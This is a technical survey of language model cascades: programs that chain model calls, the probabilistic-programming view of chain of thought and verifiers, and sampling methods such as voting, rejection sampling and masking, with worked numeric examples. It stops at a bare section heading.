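# Language model cascades: composing models and programs that call other models

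## What a language model cascade is

A language model cascade is a computer program that calls one or more language models and passes text from one call to the next. Between calls, it may also run ordinary software, such as a search engine or a calculator. The name dates from 2022, slightly after people began writing such programs. Most people who write them today call them chains, flows, workflows, or agents. "Cascade" also has an older, different meaning: a system that sends the cases a cheap model finds hard to a more expensive one.

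### Models, prompts and calls

A language model is a probability distribution over strings. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives the textbook form: take a finite alphabet and every string that one could spell with it, and the model is a distribution over that set. In practice the model builds a string one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given some text $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

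$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.05 after "I went to the", and "shop" a probability of 0.8 after "I went to the coffee". Then the probability that it continues "I went to the" with "coffee shop" is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

The text $x$ is the prompt. A call sends the model a prompt and returns a string drawn at random from the distribution. Two calls with the same prompt can therefore return different strings, unlike calls to most functions in ordinary code. A prompt may contain an instruction or a few examples of the desired pattern. A single example can be enough. In *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a prompt pairs jazz with Louis Armstrong and then gives "country" with a blank for the artist, which the model will probably fill with a country singer.

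Since a call takes in a string and gives out a string, the output of one call can go into the prompt of another. Here is a short program that does so, in Python, where `call` stands for one request to a model:

```python
def answer(question):
    thought = call("Question: " + question +
                   " Work through this step by step.")
    result = call("Question: " + question +
                  " Reasoning: " + thought +
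                  " Give only the final answer.")
    return result
```

The program sends the model a question with a request to work through it, and stores the response as `thought`. It then puts the question and the thought into a second prompt, calls the model again, and returns the output as the answer. The second call uses only the text in its prompt, so if the programmer left out the question, the model would have to guess it from the reasoning.

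A tool is any software, other than a model, that the program runs. An extra line here could send a sum from the thought to a calculator and paste the result into the second prompt.

A string passed between two pieces of software may not have the format the second one needs. Wu and colleagues found that a small edit to one prompt could make a step return a numbered list instead of short phrases, which would break the next step.

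### The 2022 definition

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a cascade as a probabilistic program in which some of the random variables are strings and a language model supplies their values. According to the paper's project page, a probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw a value at random and require that a value equal something observed. Every call to a language model is a random draw, so code that chains two calls already does the first of these.

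The second addition, conditioning, is the new part of the proposal. It means restricting a program's possible runs by fixing the values of some of its variables. In the paper's version of the program above, the question, the thought and the answer are all random variables, and the program defines a joint distribution over them. If only the question is fixed, a run of the program produces an answer. If the answer is fixed too, the problem becomes finding which thoughts lead from the question to that answer. The paper uses the same notation for chain of thought, verifiers (models that judge an answer or a step) and tool use.

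The definition also implies that, if each variable is a string, a later call depends on earlier ones only through the text in its prompt. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) shows that an engineer can lose this property without noticing. To save time, its system stores and reuses the model's internal encoding of each message, which may carry information from earlier messages that the text does not contain. Someone auditing the cascade by reading the text passed between calls could miss that information.

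Dohan and colleagues presented these ideas in a position paper at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Most of the paper restates techniques that others had already published. Its one experiment is a game of twenty questions between Alice and Bob, which are the same 137-billion-parameter model with different prompts. Alice's prompt contains a concept, and Bob asks questions about it. If Alice's reply contains the concept, ordinary code replaces it with a neutral word. Dohan and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts and discarded runs in which Bob failed to ask a question.

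They report that the model solved 29% of the tasks. Their appendix lists 11 successes, which they describe as the least abstract concepts, though "love" and "beauty" are among them. The experiment shows that one can write and run such a program, but it does not test whether the probabilistic view gives better answers than plain code would. They state that they evaluated no method beyond rejection sampling, in which the program is run repeatedly and runs that break a condition are discarded.

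### Deferral cascades

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) shares its main title with the paper by Dohan and colleagues but uses "cascade" in an older sense. In a deferral cascade, a small model answers first, and a rule decides whether to keep that answer or call a larger model. The idea has a long history in computer vision, and Gupta and colleagues cite work there from 2001. They also mistakenly cite Dohan and colleagues as an example of deferral in language processing, an easy error given the shared name.

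The two differ in what the later model does. In a deferral cascade, each model attempts the whole task, and the large model can start afresh from the original input. In a cascade in the 2022 sense, a later call usually works on the output of an earlier one. A deferral cascade can be written as a program with two calls and an if-statement between them, so it counts as a special case. But deferral is meant to reduce costs, which composition usually increases.

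### From prompt chains to coding agents

PromptChainer, from March 2022, is a visual editor in which the user draws a program as boxes and arrows. In Wu and colleagues' example, a music chatbot, one box holds a prompt that sorts incoming messages, another lists artists, a third splits that list with ordinary code, and a fourth calls YouTube. In a very small study, four Google employees used the editor and all built what they had planned, with five or six boxes on average. Some participants added steps that the model did not strictly need. One had the program draft three story outlines so they could choose a favourite before it wrote any paragraphs.

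A month later Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, connected models that handle different kinds of data, using language as the common format. To caption a photograph, their program uses an image model to identify likely places and objects and estimate how many people are present. It puts the results into a prompt for a language model, which drafts captions, and the image model ranks the drafts by how well they match the photograph. None of this needed new training. On 100 test images the program scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a standard measure of agreement with human captions, against 18.0 for the best earlier method that also needed no training. This was still far below the 152.4 scored by a system trained for the task.

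In September 2022 the research organisation Ought released the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs of this kind, with chapters on debate, search and verification. Ought's motive was safety, and its *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as breaking a sophisticated task into many small, mostly independent ones so that people can supervise the reasoning as well as the result. Programming frameworks appeared at about the same time. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) lists two from 2022: LangChain, a Python library for chaining models with each other and with other software, and Dust, a web service for designing such applications.

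In most of these programs, a person fixed the order of the calls. An agent is instead a model called in a loop, where the model chooses its next action (run a command, search, stop) based on what it has seen so far. The surrounding program is now called a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state is stored, and when the work may stop. By that description, a single call is the simplest case of an agent, with one turn and no actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

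*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. It also warns against confusing an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act, with an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it. The smallest agent harness in the paper's collection takes about 100 lines of Python and consists of a loop, one tool, a list of messages and two limits.

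The latest step is to let the model write the calling program as well. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (June 2, 2026) reports that the company released this feature for its coding agent, Claude Code, in the week before. The model writes a script for the task, and the script starts tens or hundreds of other agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, one function starts a single agent, another runs one for each item in a list, and a third runs a batch at the same time. The loops, branches and intermediate results stay in the script, and the model that wrote it receives only the final answer.

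Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a large example, the translation of the JavaScript runtime Bun from one programming language to another. The translation produced roughly 750,000 lines of code in eleven days, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed. Anthropic was showcasing its own product, and the new version was not in production when the company described it.

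### What became of the probabilistic reading

Composing calls has thus reached everyday products, but the probabilistic half of the 2022 proposal has remained a research programme. One sign is that the software Dohan and colleagues released does not appear to be widely used. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 56 downloads of it in a month from Python's main package site and found no other package that depended on it. Those figures are probably from 2025, and download counts miss people who copy the code directly.

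Commercial agents are built more simply. Barbaste and colleagues examined roughly four million lines of code and found no agent that imported a general-purpose framework such as LangChain. The companies wrote their own loops. They did not search specifically for probabilistic programming, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that engineers in this field want very little software between themselves and the model. Anthropic goes further by forbidding its workflow scripts to draw random numbers, so that an interrupted run can repeat the same calls when it restarts. Only the models introduce randomness, and the user gets one answer rather than the distribution over answers that a probabilistic program would return.

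Researchers have continued to develop this approach. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) treats model-generated code as the output of a probabilistic program, and conditions it on the result that the code should produce. In *PPDL*, Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026) present a language in which the programmer writes the calls once and attaches scores to intermediate results, and the system decides which runs get more computation. They describe it as the first probabilistic programming language for flows of model and tool calls. That is hard to accept, since the 2022 library was a probabilistic language embedded in Python, and programs written in it also used tools. The paper does not cite Dohan and colleagues, which suggests that the original proposal was not widely known.

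The newer work has better evidence than the old. On 244 school-level theorems, Mandel and colleagues' system proved about 73 when it retried a single approach and 95 when it ran forty in parallel and shifted effort towards the promising ones. Forty parallel runs without that shift proved about 88, so part of the gain comes from running in parallel. Each method was allowed the same amount of text.

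Some later work uses the vocabulary of cascades without the method. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) suggest viewing models as probabilistic functions that a harness composes, which is close to what Dohan and colleagues had in mind. However, they improve their system with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs in training, and do not use conditioning.

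### What a builder needs to know

Someone building or evaluating a cascade needs to know how to write it, whether it does better than a single model call, and whether it is safe to run.

On the second point, the evidence has changed as the models have changed. Reppert and colleagues split the reading of scientific papers into small steps. Compared with simpler programs, this raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) reports much smaller gains from adding parallel agents to a current coding agent: about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but with one model, a lone agent achieved most of it when given one extra sentence telling it to probe a reference program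 first. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a lone coding agent already makes many calls. Zhang therefore compares a cascade with a bigger cascade, and doesn't measure how much the first few extra calls help.

Cascades have both safety risks and possible safety benefits. Wu and colleagues warned in 2022 that one poor or unsafe output could affect all the steps after it. If the program also runs tools, it can act on that output. Ought hoped that readable steps would let people catch such errors before they did harm. Reppert and colleagues doubted that this advantage would last without better tools for building and inspecting such programs. Otherwise, they expected systems trained only on final results to perform better, which would leave people with fewer readable steps to check.

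## Writing a reasoning task as a probabilistic program

The two instructions that a probabilistic program adds to ordinary code, a random draw and a condition on the run, usually go by the names `sample` and `observe`. Two coin tosses are enough to show both:

```python
def two_coins():
    first = sample("heads or tails")
    second = sample("heads or tails")
    observe(first == "heads" or second == "heads")
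    return first
```

The tosses have four equally likely outcomes, and `observe` rules out two tails. The first coin shows heads in two of the three remaining outcomes, so the program returns heads with probability 2/3, although the coin is fair. The code doesn't specify how to compute this probability. A computer could list the outcomes, or run the program many times and discard the runs with two tails. Statisticians call this computation inference, and Dohan and colleagues note that the exact behaviour of `sample` and `observe` depends on the inference method.

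In a cascade, `sample` calls a language model and draws a string. `observe` can also apply to a model call, where it multiplies the current run's weight by the probability that the model would have returned a given string. A true-or-false condition multiplies the weight by one or zero, which amounts to keeping or discarding the run.

The programs below are simplified versions of those by Dohan and colleagues. Each `sample` call takes a new variable's name and the pieces of text that the call may use. The system builds the prompt from these, usually with a few worked examples in front. The original programs are best treated as pseudocode, since the verifier program in the paper's appendix uses an undefined variable as its loop limit and returns another undefined variable.

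### Summing over thoughts

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, has three variables: the question $Q$, the thought $T$ and the answer $A$.

```python
def chain_of_thought(question):
    thought = sample("thought", question=question)
    answer = sample("answer", question=question, thought=thought)
    return answer
```

The probability of one particular run is $p(T \mid Q)\,p(A \mid Q,T)$. Usually nobody cares which thought came up, only how probable each answer is overall. That is a sum over all thoughts:

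$$p(A \mid Q)=\sum_{T} p(A \mid Q,T)\,p(T \mid Q)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A shop has three boxes of four apples, and three loose apples. How many apples does it have? Suppose the model can write only three thoughts:

| Thought | Probability of the thought | Probability that it leads to 12 | Probability that it leads to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiply 3 by 4" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
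| "Multiply 3 by 4, then add 3" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Count 4, 8, 12, then the loose ones" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The most likely thought leaves out the loose apples, and given that thought, the answer is 12 with probability 0.9. Summing over all three thoughts gives 12 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53, so it is only slightly more likely than not. Someone who considered only the most likely thought would be far too confident in 12, which is wrong.

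A real model has too many possible thoughts to sum over them all. According to Dohan and colleagues, the most common approach in 2022 was to search for the single most likely thought and use only that. Self-consistency, a method from the same year, runs the program several times and returns the most common answer. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, describe this vote as an estimate of the answer with the highest total probability across all thoughts. Voting does not help in the apples example, because it amplifies whichever answer is already most probable. A single run returns the wrong answer, 12, 53% of the time, and a majority vote over 41 runs would return it about 65% of the time.

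The vote also depends on answers matching as strings. Dohan and colleagues say in a footnote that counting works because most benchmark answers are a couple of words long. A cascade that writes reports will almost never produce the same string twice, so its builder would first have to decide which reports count as the same answer.

### Conditioning on a verifier

Now add a verifier that reads each thought and passes it with probability 0.2, 0.9 or 0.8, in the order of the table. To condition on a pass, multiply the probability of each thought by its chance of passing. This gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.16, which add up to 0.53 (the same figure as before, by coincidence). Dividing by that total gives the posterior, the probabilities of the thoughts once we know that the verifier passed them: about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30. The answer 15 now has probability

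$$\frac{0.10\times0.1+0.27\times0.8+0.16\times0.9}{0.53}=\frac{0.37}{0.53}\approx0.70$$

The verifier had no access to the answers, so it changed the result only by changing how much each thought counted. The arithmetic would be just as valid with a bad verifier, and one that scored the thought without the loose apples higher would have made 12 more probable.

For reasoning in several steps, the program checks each step as it goes:

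```python
def checked_reasoning(question, steps):
    thoughts = []
    for step in range(steps):
        thoughts.append(sample("thought", question=question,
                               thoughts=thoughts))
        observe("verdict", "correct", question=question,
                thoughts=thoughts)
    return sample("answer", question=question, thoughts=thoughts)
```

If $V_t = 1$ means that the verifier accepts the reasoning up to step $t$, the distribution over answers is

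$$p(A \mid Q, V_{1:N}=1)\;\propto\;\sum_{T_{1:N}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(T_t \mid T_{1:t-1},Q)\;p(V_t=1 \mid T_{1:t},Q)\right]p(A \mid T_{1:N},Q)$$

Each step contributes two factors: the chance that the model writes that thought after the earlier ones, and the chance that the verifier accepts it. The last factor is the chance of the answer given all the thoughts. The symbol $\propto$ means we still have to divide by the total over all answers, as in the apple example.

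Rejection sampling, the simplest way to draw from this distribution, discards the whole run if any check fails. The share of discarded runs rises quickly with the number of steps. If each step passes with probability 0.8, a ten-step run passes every check with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so roughly eight runs in nine are discarded. Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, two older statistical methods, exist largely to reduce this waste.

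### Restricting what a call sees

In the programs so far, every call receives the question, so a model can settle on an answer early and write reasoning to fit it. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) prevents this by splitting each reasoning step into two calls. The first receives the question and all the known facts, and selects a few of those facts. The second receives only the selected facts and infers a new one, which the program adds to the known facts.

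```python
def selection_inference(facts, question, steps):
    for step in range(steps):
        selected = sample("selection", facts=facts, question=question)
        new_fact = sample("inference", facts=selected)
        facts = facts + [new_fact]
    return new_fact
```

In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The program selects the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and infers that lions are often white. It then selects this new fact and the fact that Greg is a lion, and infers that Greg is white. The inference call doesn't receive the question, so it can't work backwards from a guess.

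Creswell and colleagues found that the selection call often made up facts when they let it write freely. So they used the model to compute how probable each fact in the list was as the next piece of text, and chose the most probable one. This requires access to the model's probabilities, not just the text it outputs.

On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% with this program and 41.32% with ordinary chain of thought. A model forty times larger reached 44.03% with chain of thought. The paper reports 2.94% for the small model answering directly, but this probably reflects format more than reasoning, since an answer counted only if it matched the expected string exactly. When the same model chose from a list of options, it scored 57.31%. Choosing from a list is easier, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but chain of thought is a fairer baseline than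 direct answering.

The version by Dohan and colleagues drops two of these safeguards. Its selection call generates free text, which led to made-up facts. It also ends with a separate call that receives both the question and the deductions, so the final answer need not depend on the deductions. But the model's output can determine when the program stops, whereas the original runs for a fixed number of steps. The two programs' diagrams look almost the same, so a builder who wants the answer to depend on the reasoning has to check exactly which text each call receives.

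Tools need no new notation. The programmer writes an ordinary function call between two samples:

```python
def with_calculator(question):
    expression = sample("expression", question=question)
    value = calculate(expression)
    return sample("answer", question=question, value=value)
```

A calculator always gives the same output for the same input, so it adds no randomness of its own. `observe` also works on a tool's output, for instance to require that generated code pass its tests. Most inference methods run a program many times and discard most of the runs, which is harmless with a calculator but not with a tool that sends an email or places an order. The paper does not discuss this problem.

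### Learning thoughts from known answers

Questions with known answers are easy to collect, and questions with written-out reasoning are not. In the notation above, $Q$ and $A$ are known and $T$ is missing. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, train a model on such data in a loop:

1. Put a few worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write a thought and an answer for every question.
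2. Keep the thoughts that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for a thought again. Keep it if it ends in the correct answer, but delete the hint from the training data.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, and start again with the result.

Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some variables are missing. EM alternates between an E step, which uses the current model to fill in the missing variables, and an M step, which adjusts the model to fit the completed data. In STaR, the E step uses rejection sampling, which draws thoughts and answers from the model and keeps a thought if its answer is right. If no sampled answer is right, the program shows the model the correct answer and draws a thought from $p(T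 \mid Q,A)$. The M step trains the model on the resulting thoughts and answers.

Suppose the data give 15 as the answer to the apple question. Rejection sampling keeps 47% of the runs, in which the three thoughts have probabilities of about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.38. If training reproduced those proportions exactly and changed nothing else, the chance of answering 15 would rise from 0.47 to 0.76 in one round. However, 11% of the training data would be the thought that leaves out the loose apples, followed by a lucky right answer. Zelikman and colleagues warn of this problem, which is worst for questions with few possible answers, because guesses are often right.

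Trained with the STaR loop, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It scored 68.8% when the loop left out the hints and 60.0% when trained to answer directly. A model thirty times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the hints made little difference. GPT-J scored 10.7% with them and 10.1% without, both poor results but better than the 5.8% from direct training.

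STaR doesn't follow EM exactly. EM calls for random draws from the posterior, but Zelikman and colleagues took only the model's most confident output for each question, because more random sampling produced more bad reasoning and worse models. On the apple question, that output is likely to be 12, so STaR would reject it and use the hint. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

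A thought written with the answer visible is also not a true sample from the posterior. Phan and colleagues trained a model to produce such thoughts and found that it wrote much the same reasoning as it would have without the answer, then added the correct answer at the end. Its output differed from its usual text by about 0.6 nats (a unit of information) before the final answer and about 42.5 nats within it.

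The paper that introduced TRICE shares three authors with the 2022 paper on cascades and credits it as the inspiration for treating thoughts as hidden variables. TRICE stores one correct thought for each question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds, so hard questions stay in the training data. On 27 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it averaged 72.8%, against 64.6% for plain rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored higher, with 77.9% to TRICE's 74.7%. The paper's closing discussion nevertheless describes TRICE as outperforming rejection sampling on both benchmarks.

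The same derivation exposed a bias in STaR that affects much later training. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model's weights along the gradient of $p$, the direction in which $p$ rises fastest. Maximising the likelihood of the correct answers, which is the goal of EM, follows the gradient of $\log p$ instead, and that is the same gradient divided by $p$:

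$$\nabla \log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor is 2 for a question the model solves half the time, and 100 for one it solves 1% of the time. Phan and colleagues argue that without this factor, training may neglect hard questions. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents this bias towards easy questions as previously unnoticed, but Phan and colleagues had described it for STaR two years earlier.

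*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea with a one-line change to ordinary reinforcement learning. If 2 of 16 attempts at a question succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning divides their combined contribution by 16, while the new method divides it by 2. The paper proves that the average over successful thoughts is exactly the gradient of the likelihood when it covers all possible successes, not just a sample. On maths problems with a perfect verifier, the trained models used their samples up to 20 times as efficiently as models trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) restates the objective and the extra weight it gives to rare successes.

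Others have worked on the E step. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to draw thoughts directly from the posterior. Zhou and colleagues train a second model that sees the answer as a hint, and give more weight to thoughts that the main model could plausibly have written on its own. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) still uses rejection sampling. So researchers have kept treating thoughts as hidden variables for longer when training models than when writing cascades.

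### Twenty Questions

In the Twenty Questions experiment by Dohan and colleagues, Google's LaMDA played both Alice and Bob. Despite the game's name, Bob could ask at most ten questions to find the concept in Alice's prompt.

The reported 29% of tasks solved is slightly higher than the figure in the appendix, where 11 of the 40 concepts (27.5%) were solved. Reading "tasks" as conversations doesn't explain the difference, because 11 concepts account for at most 550 of the 2,000 conversations, which is also 27.5%. Perhaps the 29% leaves out the conversations that the program rejected because Bob failed to ask a question.

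The program counted a game as a success whenever the concept appeared among the words of Bob's question. In the printed conversation about "love", Bob won by asking whether the concept was abstract, "such as love or happiness". The code also seems to compare the concept with single words. If so, the seven concepts of more than one word, such as "global poverty", could never have counted as solved. Alice's answers were also unreliable. For example, when the concept was "television", she agreed that it was a game.

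The experiment is even weaker as a test of the probabilistic approach. The paper sets up an interesting inference problem, which is to fix Alice's last answer to "yes" as early in the game as possible and work out which questions Bob should have asked. But the experiment only runs the game forwards and discards malformed conversations, which an ordinary Python script could do. Dohan and colleagues name efficient inference as the main unsolved technical problem.

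### Resampling a program that the model wrote

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, from April 2026, applies the idea within a single output. A model solves a maths problem by writing a short Python program, and the system stores the probabilities the model gave to each possible token at each step. It then turns selected tokens, mainly digits and operators, back into random variables. Drawing new values for these variables produces new programs without calling the model again.

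In one problem, Martin loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats donuts. The task is to find the difference between his weight after five weeks on Cheerios and his weight after five weeks on donuts. The model wrote a program that computed the total gain and the total loss correctly, but then subtracted one from the other. The model had also given some probability to a plus sign at that point, and resampling the operator produced a program that adds the two and returns the right answer, 15.

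An `observe` statement keeps the system from drawing the original program again, so it draws a variant instead. Using five such variants for each generated program raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.71% to 84.76% on GSM8K, and from 57.12% to 60.62% on CRUXEval, where the task is to find an input that makes a given function return a given output.

The CRUXEval result is the more useful of the two because a user can run the function to see whether an input works. On GSM8K, the system checked candidates against the true answer, which nobody has in practice, so the gain shows only that the candidates more often included a program with the correct answer. Some of these programs reached it by luck. In one problem, the right calculation for a girl's sleep on one night is 6 + 1 hours, but the redrawn program got the same 7 hours from 8 − 1.

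The method also assumes that the rest of the program would have been the same whichever token the model sampled, which is often false because code depends on what precedes it. The variants are therefore rough guesses at what the model might have written, but they take almost no computation to produce, and running them soon eliminates the bad ones if there is a real check.

### What the notation adds for a builder

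The formalism's main attraction is that it separates the model from the inference method. The same program can produce answers or, as in STaR, the thoughts behind a known answer. A better inference method could also replace rejection sampling without changing the code. The notation names every hidden variable and shows which text each call depends on, which should help anyone who later inspects the reasoning.

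Writing the task as a probabilistic program helps little if the builder only runs it forwards, because without `observe` it is just a function that makes calls, which ordinary Python already handles well. The benefit appears once the program contains a check, because most builders then write a retry loop, and it is easy to write the wrong one. If the verifier rejects a thought about the apples and the program starts again with a new thought, it is doing rejection sampling and will return 15 with probability 0.70. If the program instead keeps the thought and reruns the verifier until it passes, every thought eventually passes, and the program returns 12 with probability 0.53, as if there were no verifier. The formula shows that only the first loop conditions on the check, though both look reasonable in code.

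Much of the rest depends on token probabilities, which some providers hide. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that "logprobs" (the logarithms of these probabilities) "are not supported with reasoning models". A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting logprobs with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed format. These are users' reports about one company's models, and its policy may change.

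Without token probabilities, a builder can still run programs forwards, take votes and do rejection sampling, but cannot score a given string. This rules out the selection step of Creswell and colleagues and the resampling in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*. It also makes `observe` harder to use. The verifier in the paper by Dohan and colleagues has to return the exact sentence "The reasoning is correct." If the system can't calculate how likely that sentence is, it has to wait for the model to generate it word for word, and would discard a run in which the verifier returned "Yes, that's right". Restricting the verifier to "pass" or "fail" avoids most of this problem.

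The builder can also estimate probabilities by counting, but that takes many calls. After 100 runs of the apple program, the estimated probability of 12 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so it could easily fall below one half.

Token probabilities do not replace the sum over thoughts, though. Suppose a run draws the thought "Multiply 3 by 4", and the builder reads off a probability of 0.9 for the answer 12. That is the probability of 12 given this one thought. The probability that the program returns 12, summed over all thoughts, is still 0.53.

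## Sampling answers that meet stated conditions

When a program contains a condition, its builder needs a way to find runs that satisfy it. This is awkward with language models because they write from left to right, while a condition may depend on the whole text. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is "a" with probability 0.9 or "b" with probability 0.1. The second is either "x" or "y", and the probability of "x" is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". We want only strings that end in "x".

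| String | Probability under the model | Probability given that it ends in "x" |
|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| ay | 0.891 | 0 |
| bx | 0.090 | 0.91 |
| by | 0.010 | 0 |

The strings that end in "x" have a total probability of 0.099, and dividing each of their probabilities by this total gives the last column. The model usually starts with "a", but most of the strings that meet the condition start with "b".

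Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, put this in a general form. A potential is a function that gives a string a non-negative score, with zero meaning forbidden. Here it is 1 for strings that end in "x" and 0 for the others, but it could also be a grade from another model or the result of running some code. If $p(s)$ is the model's probability for a string $s$, and $\Phi(s)$ is the product of all the potentials, the target distribution is

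$$g(s)=\frac{p(s)\,\Phi(s)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\Phi(s')$$

In the example, $Z$ is 0.099. With a real model, nobody can compute $Z$ because the sum runs over every possible text. Sampling methods work without the exact value of $Z$. They differ in how they do this, how much computation they need, and how closely their samples follow $g$.

### Running forwards and voting

The method that takes the least computation is to run the program once and keep the output. This ignores the condition, so in the example it gives a valid string 9.9% of the time. It is fine for programs that fix only the question. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, point out that the chain-of-thought programs of Dohan and colleagues are typically of this kind and need no inference method.

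Self-consistency adds a vote over many forward runs. Each vote requires a full run, but the runs can go in parallel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early test in which a vote over 40 runs raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote can succeed even if the model is usually wrong. For example, a right answer that comes up 30% of the time wins if the wrong answers scatter over many values.

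When the most common answer is wrong, as in the apple example, accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of runs, though the guide also states that it does. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies this problem on hard science questions. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for another. These figures are shares of problems and don't measure the change in average accuracy, but they do mean that agreement between runs is weak evidence on questions that are hard for the model.

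Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes this worse. It used Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, which removes most of the usual confounding differences between models. Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks, at two model sizes, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rate rose from 0.297 to 0.487.

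On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score for both reasoning models and others. The reasoning models gained fewer percentage points, 1.1 compared with 3.5, because they were already close to a perfect score. Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike, but it also leaves fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong. When votes were weighted by the model's confidence, none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority after Althoubi corrected for the number of comparisons.

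*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) adds that a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 in one attempt gains little from voting. Voting also does not impose a condition. A vote over forward runs of the two-token model would almost always return "ay".

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling does impose the condition, and the strings it keeps follow $g$ exactly. $Z$ is the share of draws the sampler accepts, so each accepted string takes $1/Z$ draws on average, or about ten in the example. If the potential is a grade between 0 and 1, the sampler keeps each string with probability equal to its grade.

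Rejection sampling becomes impractical when the desired outputs are rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tried to get toxic stories from a tiny model that writes for children, using a toxicity classifier as the potential. Rejection sampling kept 0.99% of the stories, and their average toxicity was only 0.38 out of 1. Raising the classifier's score to the tenth power brought the average to 0.91, but the sampler then kept only 0.06% of the stories, or about one in 1,700.

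Still, rejection sampling is the baseline that other methods have to improve on. It is unbiased, requires only text from the model, and can be written as a three-line loop. If one draw in five meets the condition, there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

### Masking forbidden tokens

Masking avoids this waste by blocking forbidden tokens before the model picks one. It needs only one run, and every output is valid. But in the example, it blocks neither "a" nor "b" at the first token, because both can still lead to "x". The model therefore picks "a" 90% of the time, and the mask then forces an "x", even though the model gave "x" a very low probability after "a". As a result, masking returns "ax" 90% of the time, when the correct share is 9%.

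The same problem occurs in real text. Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking, one continuation reached "30-yr fixed mortg" and could not finish the word. Each token met the limit when the model chose it, but completing "mortgage" would have exceeded it. Lew and colleagues note that two tools of the time, LMQL and Outlines, enforced constraints by masking.

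Masking also requires checking every token in the vocabulary at every step. Parsers for formal grammars are fast enough for this, but running a test suite tens of thousands of times for each generated token is not realistic.

### Importance sampling

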